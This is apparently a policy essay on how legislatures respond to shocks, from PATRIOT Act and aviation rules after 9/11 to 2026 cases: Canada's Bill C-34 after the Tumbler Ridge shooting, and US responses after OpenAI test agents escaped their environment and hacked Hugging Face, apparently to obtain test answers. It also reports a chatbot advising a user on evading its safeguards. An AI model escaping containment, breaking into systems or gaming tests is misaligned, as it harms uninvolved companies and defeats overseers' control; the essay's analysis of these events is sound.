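| December 2005 | 3 February 2006 | Nothing |
| February 2006 | 10 March 2006 | Nothing |
| March 2006 | 31 December 2009 | The "relevant" standard; a right to challenge section 215 orders in court |
| December 2009 | 28 February 2010 | Nothing |
| February 2010 | 28 February 2011 | Nothing |
| February 2011 | 27 May 2011 | Nothing |
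| May 2011 | 1 June 2015 | Nothing |
| June 2015 | 15 December 2019 | An end to bulk collection |
| Late 2019 | 15 March 2020 | Nothing |

Seven of the nine extensions only postponed the expiration date. In 2006 Congress debated the text seriously, but members argued over library records and gag orders while the most important use of the power was secret. Medine's board thought the government should have said publicly that year that it meant to collect records in bulk. At the next long renewal, after the Snowden leak, the three provisions lapsed for a day, and Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection. The deadline was useful once legislators and voters knew how the government was using the power.

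The FREEDOM Act allowed a narrower phone-records programme, but in 2018 the NSA announced that it had received records it should not have had, and it deleted three years' worth. It later halted the programme, citing limited intelligence value, cost and compliance problems, according to another report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

The three provisions expired on 15 March 2020. Four days earlier, the House had passed a bill that, according to the digital-rights group EFF, would have extended section 215 for three years with modest reforms. The Senate did not pass its own version until May, and the two houses never agreed on a text. GBH's *With Old GOP Consensus Changed, Senate Set to Resume Debate on FISA* (2020) attributes the lapse partly to Congress being busy with coronavirus relief legislation. A year later Congress had still not revived the provisions. The law on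 business records had reverted to its wording of 25 October 2001, except for investigations already open and offences already committed.

These powers expired after more than eighteen years, and Congress seems to have let them lapse more because it was distracted than because it had decided to end them. Most of the PATRIOT Act's other surveillance provisions remain in force.

### Cockpit doors and checked bags

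The hijackers took small knives through airport checkpoints and got into the cockpits. The aviation law addressed the second step by requiring regulators to mandate stronger cockpit doors, which airlines had to fit by April 2003. No hijacker has since taken control of an American passenger flight. The doors probably deserve some of the credit, though passengers also learned on 11 September to resist hijackers. But the doors can also keep a pilot out. In 2015 a co-pilot of the German airline Germanwings locked his captain out and flew the plane into a mountain, killing 150 people.

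The same law required airports to screen all checked baggage for explosives by the end of 2002, up from about 5 per cent before the attacks. The 11 September attacks had not involved a suitcase bomb. The idea came from earlier cases such as the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, and a White House commission had urged more baggage screening in 1997.

Airports began screening bags at different times, so economists could measure the effect on travel. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) used a 10% sample of domestic tickets from 1999 to 2003 to compare the change in passenger numbers at airports that had started screening with the change at airports that had not. As a check, they looked at passengers changing planes, who were not screened again and so should not have reacted.

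Screening cut the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6 per cent, and by about 9 per cent at the fifty busiest airports. On trips of under 500 miles from those airports, where driving is easiest, the number fell by about 16 per cent. Connecting traffic did not change measurably. Replacing private staff with federal employees at passenger checkpoints did not matter to travellers.

The economists estimated that airlines lost about $1.1 billion in the last quarter of 2002, and that about 129 people died on the roads that quarter because they drove instead of flying. They calculated the deaths by multiplying 3.2 million lost trips by 2.7 flights per trip, then by 15 road deaths per million fewer boardings.

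The first two steps rest on good data, although the statistical margin on the 6 per cent runs from about 1 to 11 per cent, which alone would put the deaths between roughly 30 and 230. The last step is weaker because the fifteen deaths per million came from the economists' earlier work on people who stopped flying after the attacks, and travellers who only want to avoid a queue may drive shorter distances or stay at home. The data also cannot show how long the effect lasted, since every airport was screening bags by January 2003. The study called its figure very rough. It cannot settle whether the screening was worthwhile, because nobody knows how many bombs it deterred.

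Fear of flying probably caused more deaths than the queues did. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (2009), the same economists attributed 327 road deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks, and as many as 2,300 in total.

### The pathogen rules

The 1996 antiterrorism act had already required a list of dangerous germs and controlled their transfer between laboratories. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, the PATRIOT Act was the first law to regulate possession of them. It barred "restricted persons" from access, including visitors from designated countries and Americans with criminal records. The 2002 act required anyone holding a listed germ to notify the government, and it tightened security.

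These rules fit the anthrax letters badly. After years of pursuing the wrong man, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an American scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before trial. If the FBI is right, the attacker had lawful access to anthrax when he posted the letters, later passed the new checks, and kept his access until late 2007.

Scientists worried about how the rules would affect research on vaccines and treatments. According to the review article *Pathogen Security*, Casadevall and Relman suggested that the rules might leave society more vulnerable to disease. Iowa State University had destroyed its anthrax collection in October 2001 rather than continue guarding it.

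Dias and colleagues (2010) tested this worry by analysing published papers on anthrax and Ebola, which the rules covered, and on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that they did not. After 2002, more scientists worked on anthrax and Ebola, they published more papers, and more organisations worked together. The team had expected research to become concentrated in a few large institutions, but it did not. American and foreign scientists wrote more Ebola papers together, but fewer anthrax papers of the kind that needed no live, virulent bacteria. Authors also dropped out of anthrax and Ebola research faster than before, while *Klebsiella* research saw no such change.

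The study found that each research paper on the listed germs cost roughly two to five times as many American research dollars as before. The rules probably raised costs, but the study doesn't show by how much, because the same attacks also led to a large increase in funding. Congress appropriated some $64 billion for defence against biological weapons over about a decade, and some of that went on buildings and drug development that produce few papers.

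### Homeland security and Hurricane Katrina

The Homeland Security Act created a department of about 180,000 people. A commission on national security had proposed a similar department in early 2001, built around the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). President Bush resisted the idea until mid-2002 and then adopted it under political pressure.

Birkland argues that FEMA ended up in the Department of Homeland Security because it was politically weak, not because it had done badly on 11 September. The FBI and the CIA, which had far more to do with preventing an attack, stayed out. Inside the department, terrorism took priority over floods and storms. Officials moved disaster preparedness work out of FEMA, and money for local equipment went first to gear for chemical and biological attacks. Some small cities received more than they needed, while New York and Washington received too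 little.

Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast in August 2005, a few months after the department had issued a new national response plan. Federal help was slow and confused. Birkland treats this as the predictable result of the new priorities, but he also gives reasons for caution. FEMA's decline had started before the attacks, when the administration scrapped Project Impact, a programme that helped communities reduce the damage from future disasters. The mayor of New Orleans did not carry out the city's own emergency plan, and the storm might have overwhelmed even the stronger FEMA of the 1990s. Birkland argues from the agency's history and does not measure how a separate FEMA would have done. In 2006 Congress gave FEMA its preparedness work back but kept the agency inside the department.

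### The vote on Iraq

Of the measures in the table, the Iraq resolution had the least to do with the attackers, because Iraq had no part in the attacks. Removing Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, had been official American policy since a 1998 law that funded his opponents but did not authorise an invasion.

In a speech on 7 October 2002, Bush said the country should confront Iraq now, after eleven years of living with the problem, because "we've experienced the horror of September the 11th." He argued that Iraq might give chemical or biological weapons to terrorists. The resolution authorizing force against Iraq cited the attacks repeatedly and asserted that members of al-Qaeda were in Iraq. The House approved it by 296 votes to 133 on 10 October, and the Senate by 77 to 23 early the next day.

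The Gulf War offers a rough comparison. In January 1991, with Iraqi troops occupying Kuwait, the Senate authorised force by only 52 votes to 47, and the House by 250 to 183. In 2002 the majorities were larger, although Iraq was not occupying another country. Congressional elections were also less than four weeks away, and senators who had opposed the popular war of 1991 had reason to regret it. Still, the resolution seems unlikely to have passed by such margins without the 9/11 attacks. In August 2003, 69 per cent of Americans told the Washington Post that Saddam Hussein had probably been personally involved in the attacks.

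American forces invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Congress did not repeal the resolution until December 2025.

### What the 9/11 Commission could still change

Congress created the 9/11 Commission on 27 November 2002, two days after the Homeland Security Act became law. In July 2004, the commissioners reported that they had found no working partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Their report came sixteen months after the invasion of Iraq, too late to inform Congress's vote to authorize the war.

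The 9/11 commissioners could still influence how the intelligence agencies worked together. They recommended a single national intelligence director and a national counterterrorism centre, and Congress created both five months later, in the 2004 reform. The director got less control over the Pentagon's intelligence budgets than the commissioners had wanted.

The 9/11 commissioners had less effect on laws already in operation. The Reason Foundation's *Airport Policy and Security Newsletter #11* welcomed their complaint that aviation was taking more than 90 per cent of federal spending on transport security, but by then Congress had written the baggage-screening deadline into law and airports had installed the screening machines. The commissioners also wanted Congress to put one committee in each house in charge of homeland security, but Congress left most of its overlapping committees in place.

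The 9/11 Commission also recommended a board to protect civil liberties, but the proposal took almost a decade to have any effect. The commission said the government should have to show that a power "actually materially enhances security" before keeping it. Congress set up a board inside the White House in 2004 and made it independent in 2007. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) records that the new board had no members until August 2012, while the NSA went on collecting phone records. Its chairman took office days before the first Snowden story. The board applied the commission's standard to the phone programme and recommended ending it, which Congress did seventeen months later.

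## How Canada responded to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and injured about 25 before killing herself. Five of the dead were students at the town's secondary school. Canadians then learned that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content and had not told the police. No other mass killing has come closer to changing a country's AI law, but by 5 December 2026 Parliament had not passed any such change.

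The shooting was as sudden as Birkland's definition requires, but the public learned about the AI connection in stages, and each stage prompted a new political response. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) appeared as news of the ban broke on 20 and 21 February. A few days later, Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa. He was disappointed by what they offered, according to Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would regulate if OpenAI did not change. The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June, four months after the shooting.

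In late September the American magazine Mother Jones reported on some of the chats, saying the chatbot had discussed violence with the attacker and advised her on getting around its own safeguards. Prime Minister Mark Carney then said Parliament would address AI safety in the current session. According to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026), it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or something new.

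### When OpenAI would tell the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's software for detecting misuse in conversations flagged the attacker's account, and the company banned it. OpenAI decided that the account did not meet its much higher threshold for going to the police, which required an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

On 26 February 2026 Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Solomon that the company had since made its criteria more flexible. OpenAI now accepted that a user might pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means or timing in a chat, and had brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account to police. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had evaded the ban by opening a second account. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI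 says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, the company promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

O'Leary wrote that the company had begun improving its criteria "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when but got no answer. If her description is accurate, OpenAI relaxed its threshold before the shooting and either did not recheck accounts it had already banned or rechecked them and missed this one. Solomon seems to have noticed this gap. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported in early March that he had asked OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year and consider referring it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told him that reassessments were already under way. Any company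 that lowers its threshold could recheck the messages it has already flagged without waiting for a minister to ask.

The wording of the threshold may not have been the only problem. In lawsuits against OpenAI, the victims' families and the province allege that the company's reviewers considered the risk credible and recommended telling the police, but its leaders declined. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, better criteria would have helped only if the reviewers also had the authority to act on them.

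### The argument over a duty to report

After the ban became public, some politicians and commentators asked whether the law should require AI companies to report dangerous users. One argument for a legal duty is that OpenAI had seen something worrying that the police had not. Another is that a company can change a voluntary policy whenever it likes, and its competitors may have a different one or none.

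A duty to report threats has two rough precedents. The first is Canadian law requiring internet services to report child sexual abuse material. That material is itself illegal, so a reviewer only has to recognise it, whereas reporting a threat requires predicting what someone will do. The second is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten. The plaintiffs in the lawsuits want a court to extend this reasoning to OpenAI, which no court has yet done for an AI company. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask another question, while a chatbot company has text from millions of strangers, some of it fiction.

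The number of users also makes false alarms the most serious practical objection. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. A screening system that caught all ten and wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand would flag about 10,000 innocent people, or a thousand for every real attacker. Human reviewers would clear most of them, but police would still have to visit many of the rest, and a visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

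A penalty for failing to report would make this worse, because a company would face a large fine for missing one case and nothing for filing thousands of needless reports. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association has made a similar objection to Bill C-34's rules on content, fearing that platforms will suppress lawful speech to avoid fines (Global News, *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*).

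Privacy is the other main objection. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and may stop if they think the police are reading. The law professor Michael Geist argued for making companies more open about their practices instead of having them report more people to the police. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* also reported that experts urged caution while ministers threatened a new law. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms also protects people against unreasonable searches by the state, and a court might decide that a company legally required to pass on private conversations is searching on the state's behalf.

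A narrower duty would apply only when a company's own reviewers had concluded that a user was dangerous. That would reduce false alarms and would fit the allegations about June 2025. However, a company could escape the duty by employing fewer reviewers or not scanning at all. Legislators could close that loophole by requiring companies to scan, but the privacy objection would be strongest against that requirement.

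### What Bill C-34 would require

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would create a regulator called the Digital Safety Commission and give it authority over large social media services and chatbots. The text is in House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). A company that defied the Commission's orders or misled it could face a fine of 5 per cent of its worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever was greater. The main chatbot provisions are these:

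| Subject | What the bill requires | What it leaves for later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Publicly available services that can simulate a continuing human relationship and have many users | How many users |
| Harmful content | Adequate measures to reduce the risk of seven kinds of content, including incitement to violence | Any specific measures |
| Users in crisis | If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt anyone, including themselves, an immediate interruption and directions to a crisis service with human staff | Any further measures |
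| Harmful behaviour | Adequate measures against posing as a human, manipulating users into emotional attachment, or encouraging suicide or violence | Other types of behaviour |
| Telling the police | A published plan that includes the company's criteria for telling the police, if it has any | Guidelines on when companies should do so |
| Starting date | Nothing | A cabinet order |

The bill would require the Commission to consult the RCMP and the federal Privacy Commissioner, then issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than either of OpenAI's because the risk need not be imminent. But the bill does not require companies to follow the guidelines, and it states that they need not search for harmful content.

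The responsible minister would have to start a review of the act within three years of the relevant section taking effect. The report on that review must recommend whether to require companies to notify the police, and the minister would have up to a year after the review ended to present it to Parliament. Canada might therefore not decide on a binding duty to notify until the 2030s. That is slow, but by then the minister would have several years of figures from the companies on how many users they had reported to the police, which nobody has now. The public versions of the companies' plans would leave out the circumstances of each police report, so outsiders could count these reports but not judge their quality.

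In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Geist told a parliamentary committee on 1 December that the bill left 50 key decisions for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to a Commission that does not yet exist. Some delegation is sensible, as a statute that listed specific technical measures would soon be out of date, but leaving these decisions for later means Parliament will vote without knowing what a chatbot company would have to do. In The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, welcomed the bill as a first step but said its effectiveness depended on the details.

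### The social media ban

Much of Bill C-34 predates the shooting. The government introduced an earlier online harms bill, C-63, in 2024, but it never became law. The bulletin *Bill C-34* (2026), from the law firm Torys, notes that C-63 focused on social media and that the new bill is broader. The government reconvened its expert advisory group from March to May 2026, and the bill that followed covered chatbots. The shooting was probably not the only reason for including them, since several of the chatbot rules concern emotional dependence and suicide. But the provisions on notifying the police look like a direct response to the shooting.

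The bill also sets a minimum age of 16 for accounts on social media services that cabinet will name, and much of the debate since has been about this provision. A service could get an exemption by showing the Commission that it protects children well enough. Members of Parliament debated the bill for several days in October. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), Geist describes Liberal members disagreeing over whether to call the measure a ban. A Conservative, Jacob Mantle, cited a government estimate that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating. Millions of adults might therefore have to prove their age to services that were later exempted.

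Geist focuses on the ban because he wants it removed. But MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), which is more favourable to the bill, also calls the ban the headline issue and names the definition of online hate as the other big dispute. Geist's opening statement to the committee covered the ban, the decisions left for later and hate speech. The culture minister, Marc Miller, did mention Tumbler Ridge to the committee, but as an example of what online hate can lead to.

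Opposition seems to have depended on who would bear the burden, as it did with fertiliser after the Oklahoma City bombing. Age checks could affect tens of millions of Canadians, and France's Constitutional Council had struck down the core of a similar law in August. The chatbot rules would fall on a handful of companies, and few people have publicly criticised them, although Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that private chats could end up with the police. This has not sped up the chatbot rules, because they are in the same bill as the ban. Cabinet could still bring them into force first, since the bill allows different starting dates for different provisions.

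On 5 December the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so the bill will probably pass the House. It must then go through the Senate.

### British Columbia's request

British Columbia also proposed changing the Criminal Code "to ensure a pathway to human accountability for AI's actions", in a letter from its attorney general, Niki Sharma, to federal ministers. After the Mother Jones report, she said the right changes would alter how AI companies behave. Fraser's office replied that the criminal law was "technology-neutral" and already applied to technology companies, and that Bill C-34 would work alongside it. Carney said the government's work on AI was independent of Sharma's proposal.

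Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told the Canadian Press that the Criminal Code did not need changing because Bill C-34 would create legal duties that make such cases easier to argue. That makes sense for some cases, since criminal negligence in Canada can consist of failing to do something the law requires. A company that recklessly ignored its duty to curb violent content might therefore be open to prosecution. But the guidelines on telling the police would not create a legal duty, and Canadians generally have no obligation to report a crime they think someone else may commit. Diab's argument therefore applies less to OpenAI's silence in June 2025, which caused the outcry.

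On 21 September, British Columbia and the local school board also sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court for the cost of policing, health care and a replacement school. The consultant P.K. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counted it as the thirty-eighth Tumbler Ridge case in that court. British Columbia wrote special statutes for its cases against tobacco and opioid companies, but this time it relied on general California law. OpenAI has said that the cases belong in British Columbia. It has also refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. In October it asked a judge to review the provincial privacy commissioner's order to hand over documents.

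### Would the bill have changed the outcome?

Even if Bill C-34 and all its regulations had been in force in June 2025, its age limit would have made no difference. The limit covers social media, not chatbots, and the shooter, who was 18 in February 2026, was already at least 17 when OpenAI banned her.

The content rules might have limited the chatbot's answers, but their definitions leave a gap. Under the bill, content incites violence if it "actively encourages" or threatens it. The definition of terrorist content covers instruction and training, but only for violence with a political, religious or ideological purpose. A chatbot that answered questions about weapons without encouraging anyone to use them might fall outside both definitions, though the Commission could write a rule to cover this. It is hard to tell whether the answers made any difference to the attack.

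The crisis rule would have applied only if the attacker had said she intended to hurt someone, and whether she did is not publicly known. Under the rule, the chatbot would have directed her to a crisis service, which she could have ignored. None of the chatbot duties expressly requires a company to stop a banned user from opening another account, as she did.

The guidelines on telling the police had the best chance of leading to a referral. They lacked a duty to search for accounts, but that did not matter here because OpenAI had already found the account. An official standard that did not require imminent danger would have given OpenAI's reviewers a stronger case for a referral and made it harder for its leaders to refuse. The leaders could still have refused, and OpenAI's own change of criteria might have had much the same effect without any law.

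A referral in June 2025 would have given the RCMP more than seven months before the shooting. Their response would have depended on what they already knew about the shooter and what the law allowed them to do about someone who had not yet committed a crime. Bill C-34 does not change their powers.

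## How the United States responded when AI agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached some internal data and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets it hosts. The attack injured nobody. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models broke into an uninvolved company's systems entirely on their own.

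By 5 December, Congress had passed no law in response to the Hugging Face break-in, though the White House had obtained voluntary promises from six companies and California had sued OpenAI. The break-in caused no deaths, and the US government was unwilling to legislate. In Canada, by contrast, eight people had died at Tumbler Ridge and the government was willing to legislate.

### How the news came out

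The agents first tried to leave the test environment around 9 July, and they attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's staff stopped them, informed law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July, without knowing whose models had attacked them. OpenAI found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July and announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

OpenAI announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say how long that had taken. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that the company had noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew of it. OpenAI's technical report in August confirmed a delay of about a week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which also covered a separate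 inquiry by two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

No federal law required OpenAI to report the escape. California, Illinois and New York have laws on the most capable models, but Covino and colleagues judged that the incident probably fell below those laws' reporting thresholds. In July, legislators therefore relied largely on what the two companies chose to publish.

Hugging Face's notice described an attack that an AI system carried out from end to end, but the bills and letters in Congress came only after OpenAI's announcement five days later. While the agents' origin was unknown, people could see the attack as a new kind of cybercrime. Once they knew the agents came from a leading American developer's own tests, they had reason to ask whether such companies could control what they were building.

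| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and cybersecurity |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI discovers that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
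| 31 July | Leaders of a House subcommittee ask OpenAI for a briefing |
| 3 September | Members of Congress introduce the Stop Rogue AI Act |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 4 October | Trump announces a White House task force on AI |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 18 November | The Government Accountability Office reports on chatbots and attack planning |
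| 3 December | The task force announces deadlines for hiring outside auditors |

### Old bills and a new argument

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to restrict, suspend or shut down their models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in an emergency. A company that ignored a shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article posted by Lieu's office, lists four groups that backed the bill, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

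A kill switch would probably not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI could already turn its models off, but for about a week it did not know that it needed to. It deactivated the unreleased model after the incident. The bill's lesser-known provisions fit the case better. They would require companies to preserve the records that investigators need and to report certain incidents to the department, although a company could report an escape only after noticing it.

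The sponsors probably had much of the bill ready, since two days is hardly enough time to write graduated emergency powers and two levels of daily penalty. Lieu also cited an earlier worry about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

The FRONTIER Act, which appeared on the same day, has a clearer history. The bill, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make large developers publish a framework for dealing with dangerous models, including for determining whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". It would also override state laws on AI development for three years. In June, the law firm Pillsbury had described a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. The bill's main bargain, federal rules in exchange for limits on state laws, therefore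 predated the break-in by several weeks.

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill under which the Energy Department would test advanced AI systems, including for loss of control. In September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that incidents involving "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This is a good example of what Kingdon's followers call coupling. The bill fits the incident fairly well, since OpenAI did lose control of its models during a test.

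John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were also working on a bill that built on one a Senate committee had approved in July 2024 (Axios, *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills*, 2024).

On 31 July, the Republican chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee and its senior Democrat wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt" the attack as it happened. They also raised a problem that Hugging Face had described. Safeguards on leading commercial AI models had blocked its staff from using them to analyse the attack, because the material looked like hacking, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model, which anybody can download and run.

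### Why no bill reached a vote

Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of the bills would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits.

That same week the House did pass a bill that would make state regulators consider a standard under which utilities charge data centres the full cost of the new power they need. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the midterm elections on 3 November was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs. Higher power bills affect voters in many districts, while the break-in mainly harmed one technology company, whose services kept running.

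President Trump opposed new restrictions outright. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker who decides which bills the House votes on, said companies "can self-police" and warned that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. He also signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess ending after the elections.

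Senate leaders were less hostile but did not commit to anything. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Thune thought his bill with Klobuchar was the right approach but was unsure it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution close to a vote. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, wanted to know whether the parties could agree. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed a light-touch law and objected to overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans needed Democratic votes to pass one.

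The industry's position changed over the summer. In July, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had called for more regulation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted unrestricted open models so that defenders could use them. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their own products could threaten humanity's existence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said the industry must slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed.

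This should have made legislation easier, since the usual opponents of a new rule are the companies that would have to follow it. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never seen an industry ask for regulation this way. But Johnson used the same warnings to argue for doing nothing, saying that companies that wanted to slow down could simply do so. He ignored the risk that a company slowing down alone could lose ground to its rivals, which is why companies might want a law.

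Safety groups did not unite behind a single bill either. Several liked the Kill Switch Act, but some safety advocates disliked the FRONTIER Act, the broadest bill, because it would override state laws. Those were the country's only binding laws on the most capable models, so replacing them with a weak federal rule could have left the public worse off, though the override may have been necessary to win Republican votes.

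This left Congress without a majority for any one bill, and members did not feel they had to find one. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explaining why: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Warner evidently did not count the recent attack on Hugging Face as such a moment, even though an AI system had carried it out without anyone telling it to.

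Before July, some security experts had predicted that it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make policymakers act. The break-in may have been that event. As in Birkland's account of Three Mile Island, the damage was hard to see and opinion was already divided. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that the incident might not prompt regulation on its own, but that it came only months after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed American officials. If he is right, several such incidents could together prompt the regulation that one did not. In the Senate, though, several Republicans said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on 15 September.

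### What the executive branch did

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the federal government's most formal step on advanced AI in 2026, on 2 June, before the break-in. The order told agencies to strengthen their defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks and to set up a voluntary process for the government to test developers' models for up to 30 days before release. It ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump had withdrawn an earlier draft in May, partly because its review period was longer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*.

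The order followed the April debut of Mythos, whose hacking ability worried security officials and financial regulators. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office.

The order's testing process would probably not have prevented the attack. One of the two models was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release review would have missed it. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, had in effect been reviewed. OpenAI said the government had asked it to hold back the model's initial release, and it made the model widely available on 9 July after talks about safeguards. The agents first tried to leave their test environment around that day. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test,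 so anything the government had learned about the public version would have been of little use. Covino and colleagues proposed extending the process to models that companies use only internally. The administration finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The break-in had more influence on the accord that Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The leaders promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. They also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", as OpenAI's agents had done. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) connected the scrutiny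 of the administration to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their agents had hacked other companies.

Other pressures were closer in time to the accord than the break-in was. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, but less than three weeks after the company leaders' call for a slowdown and five weeks before the midterms. A poll in mid-September found that 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and that 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good. The preference for self-policing predated OpenAI's disclosure of the incident, as the White House was reportedly already considering an industry-run standards body. The break-in seems to have influenced what the companies promised more than the president's decision to seek promises.

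Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Its text says that turning its steps into law "may make sense" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to oversee AI policy. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. Its first directive told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their products. The immediate cause was an incident separate from the Hugging Face attack, in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications that a federal department had to deal with (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).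 The task force issued the directive before formally adopting its charter, which *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported two days later.

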